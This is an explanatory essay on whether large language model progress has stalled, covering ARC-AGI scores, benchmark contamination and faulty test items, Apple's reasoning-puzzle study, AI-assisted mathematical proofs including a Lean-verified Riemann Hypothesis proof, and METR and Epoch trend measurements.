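The first example fits several rules, such as "put yellow inside any green shape". The second narrows them down, because its green shape has an opening and nothing turns yellow. The rule is to turn black cells yellow if green completely encloses them. In the test grid, only the left shape is closed, so the answer has one yellow cell, in the middle of that shape. The solver has to produce the whole grid, and one wrong cell counts as failure.

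Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can get a system to almost any level of skill with enough training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new tasks, given what it already knows and how much practice it has had. His hidden test puzzles therefore come with only a few examples each and follow rules that the public puzzles don't use, so memorizing the public answers should help little. They require no knowledge beyond what small children have, such as how to count and recognize objects.

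On this first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, LLMs did stay near zero for years. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, scores rose from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Then in December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. Extending the 2020 to 2024 trend would have given a score of about 6%.

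### The row of zeros

The foundation released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, on March 24, 2025. Within weeks, a skeptic wrote online that a chart of OpenAI models' scores on it would be mostly flat, and listed 0.0% for GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3-mini-high. Another reader checked the announcement and found zeros for only two of the seven, GPT-4.5 and o3-mini-high, both under restricted conditions. On the foundation's leaderboard, those two scored 0.8% and 1.5%. The announcement didn't mention the other five, so the skeptic had apparently assumed their scores.

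The assumption was probably right, since GPT-2 would very likely fail a puzzle that GPT-4.5 fails. But a row of zeros like this would appear even if the models had improved enormously. Benchmark makers look for tasks that current models fail, and older models usually fail those tasks too. We can't learn how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-2 from a test that both fail completely.

To the skeptic's credit, they made a testable prediction in the same exchange. They wrote that a high score on ARC-AGI-2 would show a small step toward AGI, and that the lack of a high score over the next several years would show slow progress or none.

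| Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 3.0% (o3) | Not yet released |
| February 2026 | 84.6% | Not yet released |
| March 2026 | | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | 92.5% | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | | 62.7% on the Standard harness, 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness |

The high score came in less than a year. By the skeptic's own standard, it was a small step toward AGI. The skeptic had said in advance that even a score of 100% would not show that a system was an AGI.

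ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the static grids with small games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so a model has to try actions, watch what happens and work out what counts as winning. The score also depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people, so it is not the percentage of games won. Humans can solve all of the games. At launch, scores were again near zero, with the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, at 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July.

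Both September figures are for GPT-6 Astra, which the ARC Prize Foundation tested on the day of its release. They differ because of the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. A long game produces more text than a model can usefully process at once, so something has to store, shorten or drop the record of earlier moves. The Standard harness does this the same way for every company's model. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use its developer's own features for managing a long record, in this case OpenAI's.

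OpenAI said that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, and said it was not claiming that Astra is an AGI. The news site The Next Web attributed OpenAI's number to the harness rather than the model. The Standard figure is clearly better for judging whether the network itself has become smarter, because it holds the surrounding software fixed. Someone choosing a product may prefer OpenAI's figure, since they will use the model with its developer's software anyway. Even the lower figure is far above zero, so the dispute is about how large the gain was.

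### How a flat score can hide progress

Errors compound over many steps, which makes models unreliable on long jobs and can also make their scores look flat. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right with probability p, it gets all ten right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting one step right (p) | Chance of getting all ten right (p¹⁰) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
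| 99% | 90% |

Between the first two rows, the model's success rate per step rises from 50% to 80%, but its score on a 100-task test rises only from about 0 to 11. The next improvement, from 80% to 95%, is half as large in percentage points but adds about 49 points to the score. Someone who sees only the scores will think the model didn't improve for a long time and then improved suddenly.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the way a test is scored can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Other researchers had reported that abilities such as multiplying two-digit numbers were absent in small models and appeared abruptly in large ones. Schaeffer and colleagues noted that these reports mostly relied on all-or-nothing scoring. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct sums, performance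 rose smoothly with size. In a large collection of benchmarks, they found that more than 92% of the reported jumps came from two scoring rules, one of which requires an exact match with the right answer. They also produced artificial jumps in image-recognition networks by scoring them harshly.

The argument supports the forecasters less than it seems to, because a model would score zero whether it was improving at each step or not improving at all. Telling these apart requires measuring the steps separately, and for most benchmarks nobody has published such measurements. A skeptic can also point out that one of the steps may require something the model can't do at all. In that case p is zero for that step, and the product stays at zero however much the model improves at the other nine.

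The rise on ARC-AGI-2 may have been less sudden than it looked, but it was still large. If a puzzle took ten steps, going from 3.0% to 84.6% would mean going from about 70% to 98% on each step, with about one-eighteenth as many errors. Even under the formula, then, a model can change a lot during a sudden rise, although people sometimes use the formula to argue that it hardly changed.

### When rising scores mislead

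Skeptics also make the opposite complaint about benchmarks, that scores can rise when ability doesn't. The simplest cause is contamination, which happens when a model's training data includes test questions or close copies of them. Researchers at Scale AI, a data company, checked for this in 2024 by writing new school arithmetic problems in the style of a popular public test. Some models scored several percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests they had partly memorized the old ones. The leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets, so contamination explained little of their performance on the public test.

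A company can also train a model on material that resembles a test without using the actual questions. Such training may well have helped on ARC. In its review of 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation noted that Google's Gemini 3, while working on a puzzle, referred to colors by the numbers used in ARC's data files, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the color code. The foundation took this as a strong sign that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. Each hidden puzzle has its own rule, so the model can't simply have recalled the answers, but practice on thousands of similar puzzles gives a model the kind of skill gained through training that Chollet had wanted to exclude. The rapid rise on ARC-AGI-3 is harder to attribute to practice on ARC's older puzzles, because its games look very different, though companies could build practice games too.

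Tests can also contain faulty questions. SWE-bench Verified, long the standard test of programming, has 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model changes the code to fix a problem and is scored on whether the project's automatic tests then pass. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models most often failed to solve, 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions. In 35.5% of them, the tests required the fix to be written in a particular way, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the problem description didn't mention. The audit also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems and their solutions. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability and stopped using it.

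These two faults push the score in opposite directions. The faulty tests affect about 82 of the 500 problems, so a model that wrote a correct fix every time might still score only around 84%, and its score would level off there even as it continued to improve. A model that remembered the original fixes could also pass the faulty tests, because its answers would match the details those tests require. A score well above 84% would therefore be a reason to suspect that the model had remembered the fixes. Near the top of this benchmark, neither a plateau nor a further rise is good evidence about programming ability.

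Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had a similar problem with FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics questions whose answers it keeps private. In June 2026 it corrected errors in 42% of the questions. When the hardest level, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5% of the original 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the 43 problems in the corrected set. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, but even if half of the original problems had been impossible to get right, the early score would have been only about 10% of the others, so the corrections can't account for much of the gain. The later score also calls for caution because OpenAI, which made GPT-6 Astra, paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems, though Epoch holds some back.

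A high score can depend on very few test items. Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to a limited group in spring 2026, could turn bugs into working attacks on a version of the Firefox browser that lacked some of its usual defenses. The model fully succeeded in 72% of attempts, against about 1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all of the successes used the same two bugs, so the 72% figure does not mean that the model could exploit most bugs. When Anthropic removed those two, the rate fell to 4.4%.

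This evidence shows that skeptics are right to distrust a single score, but not that progress is flat. If ability were constant, contamination would have to get worse with each release, on test after test, for scores to keep rising. Researchers can check for this by using new or unpublished questions, and results on both the fresh arithmetic problems and ARC's hidden puzzles suggest that much of the rise comes from real improvement.

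### Apple's puzzles and the replies

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al.), which many skeptics took as confirmation that reasoning models don't reason. The study avoided standard benchmarks because of contamination and instead used four puzzles whose difficulty the researchers could raise gradually. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 disks need 7 moves and 10 disks need 1,023.

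"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models, such as o3-mini and the thinking version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with ordinary LLMs. The ordinary models did as well or better on easy puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size, both kinds failed every time. As they approached that size, the reasoning models also wrote less reasoning, although they were still below their output limit. Putting the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt didn't help. This was perhaps the most damaging result, because following a known procedure should be much easier than finding one.

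Alex Lawsen, who works at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He noted that the study required models to list every move, and that the list for a tall tower approaches or exceeds the longest answer a model can give. Some models wrote that they were cutting the list short. Another of the puzzles, in which pairs of people cross a river under certain restrictions, has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so models had been marked as failing an impossible task. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, the models he tried wrote correct ones. He later described his paper as something of a joke, with mistakes of its own, but its point about the river puzzle was correct.

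*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues in Spain, then repeated Apple's experiments. When the river puzzles were limited to ones that have a solution, a model could solve very large ones, with more than a hundred pairs. But the models still failed at the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, even when the researchers let them work in smaller stages. Apple's result therefore reflected a real limit of the models as well as the design of its tests.

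The ten-step formula suggests how to interpret the rest. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right will complete a 10-disk tower about 36% of the time (0.999¹⁰²³), and one that gets 99% right will almost never complete it. So a small, constant error rate would produce a total collapse at some height even in a model that understood the puzzle. In late 2025, Meyerson and colleagues at the software company Cognizant reduced these errors by telling a small model the strategy, having it produce one move at a time, and taking a vote among repeated attempts at each move. The system solved a 20-disk tower, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. Most of the credit belongs to the voting scheme, and a skeptic can fairly say that a system that needs voting to follow simple instructions isn't reasoning as people do.

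The study is weak evidence on whether progress has been flat. It tested models from a single period, so it can't show whether later ones got better. It also found that the reasoning models, the newer kind, beat the older kind on the moderately hard puzzles.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Contamination can't explain a correct answer to a question that no one had answered before. Unsolved math problems make good tests of this kind because experts or software can check a proof. They also help test another skeptical claim, that LLMs only rearrange what they have read and never produce a new idea. In the autumn of 2025 one skeptic wrote that LLMs had produced trillions of words, but nobody had yet got a novel scientific discovery or theoretical insight out of one.

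Epoch's FrontierMath Erdős set consists of open problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. By Epoch's count, AI solved 2 of 68 (3%) in the run that gave it a fixed budget. Astra scored almost 98% on Tier 4, whose problems already had answers. This gap suggests that scores on solved problems, even difficult ones, are a poor guide to research. The Erdős figure is also useful because Epoch reported both failures and successes.

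OpenAI's announcements have mostly been collections of successes. In May 2026 it released an AI-generated disproof of a well-known conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing open problems and stated that the May disproof had already inspired further work. Scientific American reported that experts who read the nearly 250-page paper were frustrated to find that two of the most exciting results used ideas from the recent literature without properly citing them. OpenAI had said that there had been no progress on the main result for these problems for at least a decade. The results can still be correct and new, but this reuse of recent ideas is what skeptics would predict if LLMs were mainly good at finding an existing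 idea and applying it somewhere else.

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that they form 372 families of related results and that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, the model solved at most about 9% of them. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and a solution to a question about operator algebras open since the 1940s. An independent advisory group of mathematicians said the batch includes solutions to hundreds of open questions but did not endorse them.

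The checking is far from complete. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported the first withdrawals. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, a sign error invalidated an argument in one of the three and affected the other two, and OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the majority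 of results that nobody has checked in Lean.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems on which the model failed. The company has given a rough number of attempts, but outsiders can't see which problems the model failed to solve or how OpenAI chose the problems. Informal probes drew a similar complaint, because testers published the failures but not the number of attempts. Some of OpenAI's questions were very specialized or went against what experts believed, and several mathematicians doubted that anyone at the company would have thought of them. They suspected that the model had posed these questions itself, and OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked. If it did, that would count against the claim that LLMs have no ideas of their own, since finding a good question is a large part of research. It would also make the success rate harder to interpret, because a model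 might pose questions that it can answer.

Opinions about the quality of the texts vary. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the day of their release began a new era for mathematics.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which he said he had found with Claude. It was the best-known unsolved problem in mathematics. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is the infinite sum

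ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2.

The zeros matter because they control how regularly prime numbers occur. Carl Friedrich Gauss found a formula that estimates how many primes there are up to a number x. For x = 1,000,000, the formula gives about 78,627, and the actual count is 78,498 (Datta 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). The Riemann Hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that the formula's error never exceeds some constant multiple of √x · log x.

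Alpöge published no readable proof, only a Lean library of 17 million lines. This would normally invite suspicion, particularly as Anthropic had gone public the day before, but people can check the proof without trusting him or the company. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. The communities first confirmed that the statement in Mathlib, Lean users' shared library of mathematics, expressed the hypothesis correctly, because Lean can also verify a proof of the wrong statement. Experts had already vetted that statement. Dozens of people then compiled the code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's. Several separate programs also checked the proof, two of which come with formal proofs, based on set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

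The communities' certificate covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge's library also contains the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which makes the same claim for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report that draws on Sutherland's log of the checks, notes that the result does not automatically extend to wider classes of functions. Some additional checks were still running on November 22, but the finished ones had found no errors. Datta reports that one team has since compressed the proof to about 76,000 lines and also found it correct.

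One of OpenAI's October manuscripts had claimed a weaker result, that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Alpöge's proof implies this result, but the argument in OpenAI's manuscript could still be invalid.

By the end of November 2026, the three bodies of evidence differed widely in reliability. Epoch had counted two successes on the Erdős set, fewer than half of OpenAI's main results had a formal proof, and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis had passed about the strictest checking that exists. The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the institute's president said that the prize rules date from before AI, so the delay is not a sign that the institute has found a mistake.

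### Whether LLMs produce new ideas

If Claude did a substantial part of the work, the claim that LLMs can only reproduce what is in their training data is wrong, because no complete proof existed for it to copy. Another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, had written a manuscript of more than 900 pages without AI and shared it privately, but he said it was incomplete, and it has gaps.

Claude's share of the work is less certain than the proof itself. Alpöge is an expert who had wanted to solve this problem since his student days. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* gives his account of who did what. He started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who had proved a similar statement in a simpler setting using a technique from calculus that has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge looked for a substitute and found a chain of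 mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial later steps, wrote that it "far outpaced" him near the end, and admitted that he is not yet expert in the parts it contributed.

This account comes from one employee of the company and concerns a model that had not yet been released (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*). No outsider can check the account by giving the same model the problem without Alpöge. But as a mathematician he had reason to claim more of the credit for himself, and it seems unlikely that he would falsely say the model understood the proof better than he did.

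Some skeptics make the narrower claim that LLMs combine known methods and never invent one. The evidence doesn't settle this yet. The mathematician Terence Tao said in a March interview, quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, that people prize problems like this one because a solution should require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that had seemed unrelated. Alpöge's description sounds like a new connection, and the Lean and Mathlib communities refer to "new ideas in this proof". But the Oxford mathematician James Maynard observed that no human fully understands the proof yet, and Understanding AI says it is too early to tell whether the proof will yield ideas that others can use. The distinction may also matter less than it seems, because human mathematicians mostly combine known methods too, and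 nobody concludes that they have no ideas.

A skeptic might suspect that companies pick famous problems that happen to suit AI. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for decades. He argued that this explanation was reasonable for earlier results but not for this one, because people had named the Riemann Hypothesis in advance as a warning sign more often than any other problem. That is a good reply to the charge of selection, but it doesn't show that the ability extends beyond mathematics.

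Ruthenis had named solving mathematics as an early test of his predictions. He can still argue that the skill may not carry over to other fields, because a computer can check the answers in mathematics. Yudkowsky expects the methods to work for anything that people can definitely test, which includes much of AI research but excludes a great deal of ordinary work. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) compares the proof to Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016 to the astonishment of experts. The comparison supports both sides, because nobody had taught AlphaGo that move, which shows that a program can have a new idea, but AlphaGo never learned to do anything except play Go.

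## Trend series: how forecasters measure exponential growth

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis shows what a model could do in 2026 with a mathematician's help, but not how quickly models reached that level. A single benchmark isn't much better for measuring speed, because it covers only the few years in which scores climb from near zero to near the maximum. Forecasters therefore look for a scale that can measure both GPT-2 and GPT-6 Astra. They mostly use METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

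### How METR measures a time horizon

METR ranks tasks by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the method, which begins with a collection of 170 tasks that a computer can mark, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person about 3 seconds. Another, which takes just under an hour, is to write a program that converts data files to a new format, working out the conversion rules from only a few examples. An 8-hour task is to make a program for testing stock trades run 30 times faster.

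METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks and times them. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average, and their attempts for the 2025 study took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts (the nth root of the product of n times), so 1 hour and 4 hours average to 2 hours. The researchers estimated the length of tasks that nobody had timed.

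Next, each model tries each task about eight times in a harness. Every attempt counts as either a success or a failure. For each model METR fits the curve

p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and p is the model's chance of success. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. METR chooses h and β to fit the model's results as closely as possible. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is ½, so h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. The value of β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. A typical model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes would therefore succeed at about 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of 5-hour tasks.

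METR plots each model's horizon on a logarithmic axis against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. In the 2025 study, the horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, and the fitted doubling time was 207 days.

A 2-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 2 hours, though it is often misread as the time the model spends working. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR wants tasks in which later steps depend on earlier ones, such as fixing a complicated program where each repair exposes another fault. A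 thousand 1-hour math problems wouldn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a team could divide them up.

The human times show how long the tasks take someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, because neither the people nor the models get any background beyond the instructions. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people.

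### Why the start date matters

In January 2026 METR published new estimates based on 228 tasks, 31 of which take people 8 hours or more. GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had one of 320 minutes. The two releases are 986 days apart, so

log₂(320 / 3.5) ≈ 6.5 doublings, and 986 / 6.5 ≈ 151 days per doubling.

METR gets its own figures by fitting lines to all the models in a period, and the figures vary a great deal depending on when the period starts. The last column below gives the date when each line, extended from Opus 4.5, would reach a horizon of 167 hours, or one working month.

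| Models included | Fitted doubling time | Growth per year | Month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | February 2027 |

The start date matters so much because growth was uneven. The first version of GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, had a horizon of 3.6 minutes, and GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had one of about 5 minutes. The horizon therefore grew by only half a doubling in the fourteen months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It then doubled six times in the eighteen months from GPT-4o to Opus 4.5, about once every 93 days. Starting the two-model calculation at GPT-4 Turbo instead of GPT-4 hardly changes the first horizon, but it cuts the doubling time from 151 days to 116.

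On these figures, Marcus was right in April 2024 that the models had barely improved since GPT-4, but the pause ended soon afterwards. Even the pause is uncertain, because on METR's earlier set of tasks GPT-4 Turbo scored 8.5 minutes and GPT-4 scored 5.4. The new set lowered both scores and raised those of recent models. This change of tasks alone cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

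A late start date can be justified. If developers found a better way to train models in 2024, the rate since then is the better guide to next year, but if they only had a burst of easy gains, the longer average is better. A forecaster can't tell which happened from the trend line alone. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) avoids choosing a single start date by giving separate doubling times of about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days over the long run.

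The early part of the line is also the least certain. METR did not test GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so the 196-day figure combines their old scores with other models' new scores. OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so their old scores came from substitutes that OpenAI said performed equally well.

Errors in the horizons affect the doubling time less. In March 2026 METR corrected a fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons, and the correction lowered some of them by about 20%. Lowering Opus 4.5's horizon by that much would change the doubling time only from 151 days to 159. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied how METR handles human times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, although the horizons changed much more.

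### The measurements of 2026

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. According to Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, this was twice the estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. But the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection, so few remained that could show the limits of its abilities, and the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. For much of the year, then, the best-known chart in the debate couldn't show whether progress was speeding up or slowing down.

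METR extended its measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news outlet The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

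Those figures are third-hand and rounded, but we can compare them with the lines from January. Astra came out 283 days after Opus 4.5. The 196-day line would put Astra's horizon at about 14 hours, the 131-day line at 24 hours and the 89-day line at 49 hours. A 40-hour week falls between the predictions of the two faster lines. METR measured Astra on different tasks, so we can't tell from this comparison which of those two rates is right, but a return to the slow growth of 2023 would have left the horizon far below 40 hours.

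The models also did badly on the update's tasks that require judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A skeptic can fairly say that the exponential trend concerns work with checkable answers. But the reported results on judgment cover only one point in time, so they don't show whether judgment has been flat. METR would have to give the same tasks to older models to find out. Naam makes a related objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), where he argues that horizons on companies' own research tasks are far shorter than those on benchmarks.

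### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index measures progress without timing anyone. It combines the scores of many models on dozens of benchmarks, although no model has taken all of them. Epoch assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = σ(α · (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α determines how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. This is METR's formula with a different measure of difficulty. METR gets the difficulty of a task from human times, while Epoch estimates C, D and α together, choosing the values that best match all the scores.

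The method can compare models that have no test in common, as long as other models' scores connect them. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy test, model B scores 95% on the easy test and 50% on a hard one, and model C scores 95% on the hard test. If α is the same for both tests, B is as far above A as C is above B. Easier tests determine an old model's place, so a score of zero on a harder benchmark does little harm.

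The formula doesn't fix the size of a point, so Epoch set the scale by assigning scores of 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Zero on this scale is arbitrary, as it is in Celsius, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. GPT-4 scores 125.8 and GPT-6 Astra scores 167, but that doesn't make Astra a third more capable.

Using data up to December 2025, Epoch found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year instead of 8. With data up to September 2026, Epoch put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The best score went from 142.3 for o1 in December 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 eight months later, and Astra added another 17 points in the following thirteen months. Growth on this index has therefore been fairly steady since it sped up in 2024. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских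 задач* (2026), a Russian report on OpenAI's research, gives a slightly higher rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, based on OpenAI's internal version of the index.

Combining many benchmarks into one index reduces the effect of faulty questions in any single benchmark, but not the effect of a bias that most of them share. If companies prepare their models for all the popular tests, the index will rise faster than general ability.

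METR also found evidence of a further acceleration inside Anthropic when it examined the company's internal data from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on the benchmark index that Anthropic uses has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster by comparison. It also noted that the index covers tasks that are easy to check.

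Outsiders can't verify the finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The acceleration also depends partly on models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

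### The argument from extrapolation

Forecasters use these series to argue that rapid progress will continue. The argument has four premises:

1. The length of task that the best models can complete has grown exponentially since 2019.
2. During that time developers changed their methods several times, from larger pretraining runs to training on people's ratings and then to reasoning models, and the growth continued.
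3. The latest measurements show no slowdown.
4. A trend that has survived such changes will probably continue unless there is a specific reason for it to break.

If this is right, continued growth is the default, and the skeptic has the burden of proof. Forum users often reply to predictions of a plateau that the trend has outlasted earlier predictions of its end, so anyone who expects it to break now should say what will break it. METR similarly says it fits an exponential rather than a curve that levels off because it has seen no evidence of slowing. Fox wrote in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer from when the longest horizon was 12 hours, that the current approach to AI was "clearly not hitting a wall so far".

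The argument has the advantage of not depending on a theory of how LLMs work. In April 2024 someone could have given several plausible reasons why progress was ending, and a forecaster who ignored those reasons and extended the trend line would have predicted better than one who believed them. Skeptics who are confident that LLMs can't reason have to explain why that confidence is a better guide than the trend line.

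The usual objection is that a trend without a known cause is weak evidence about the future. Bacteria in a dish may double every 20 minutes, and someone who counts them for a few hours will get an excellent exponential fit. Someone who knows how much food there is can predict when the growth will end, but the counts alone give no sign of it. On this view, forecasters also need to say what makes the horizon grow and whether that input will run out.

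*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimates that horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It links the faster rate to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for answers that pass a check. Companies had been using only a small part of their computing power for this, so they could increase that part much faster than the total. If the total triples in a year while reinforcement learning's share rises from 1% to 10%, reinforcement learning gets 30 times as much computing power. Once the share reaches 50%, raising it further can at most double the amount.

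The post therefore predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It gives the kind of specific reason that forecasters ask for, although for slower growth and not a halt. The slowdown had not clearly arrived by November 2026, since a doubling time of 3.6 months equals tenfold growth a year. After its months at Anthropic, METR reported no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months. It was not confident in this conclusion, and said its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work.

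The premise about changes of method supports both sides. It shows that the trend doesn't depend on any one technique, but it may also mean that each technique eventually stops producing gains and growth continues only because someone finds another. Horizons barely rose in the year after GPT-4, then rose rapidly with reasoning models, and a forecaster in early 2024 could not have predicted reasoning models from the trend line alone. Fox grants that breakthroughs like this are hard to anticipate.

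For these reasons the argument is much stronger over one or two doublings than over many. Going from tasks that take a 40-hour working week to tasks that take a working year of about 2,000 hours requires 5.6 doublings, or about 20 months at the reported rate. Forecasts that far ahead also depend on knowing how long such tasks take people, which is hard to measure. In the January 2026 collection, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take 8 hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

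### Exponential in which units

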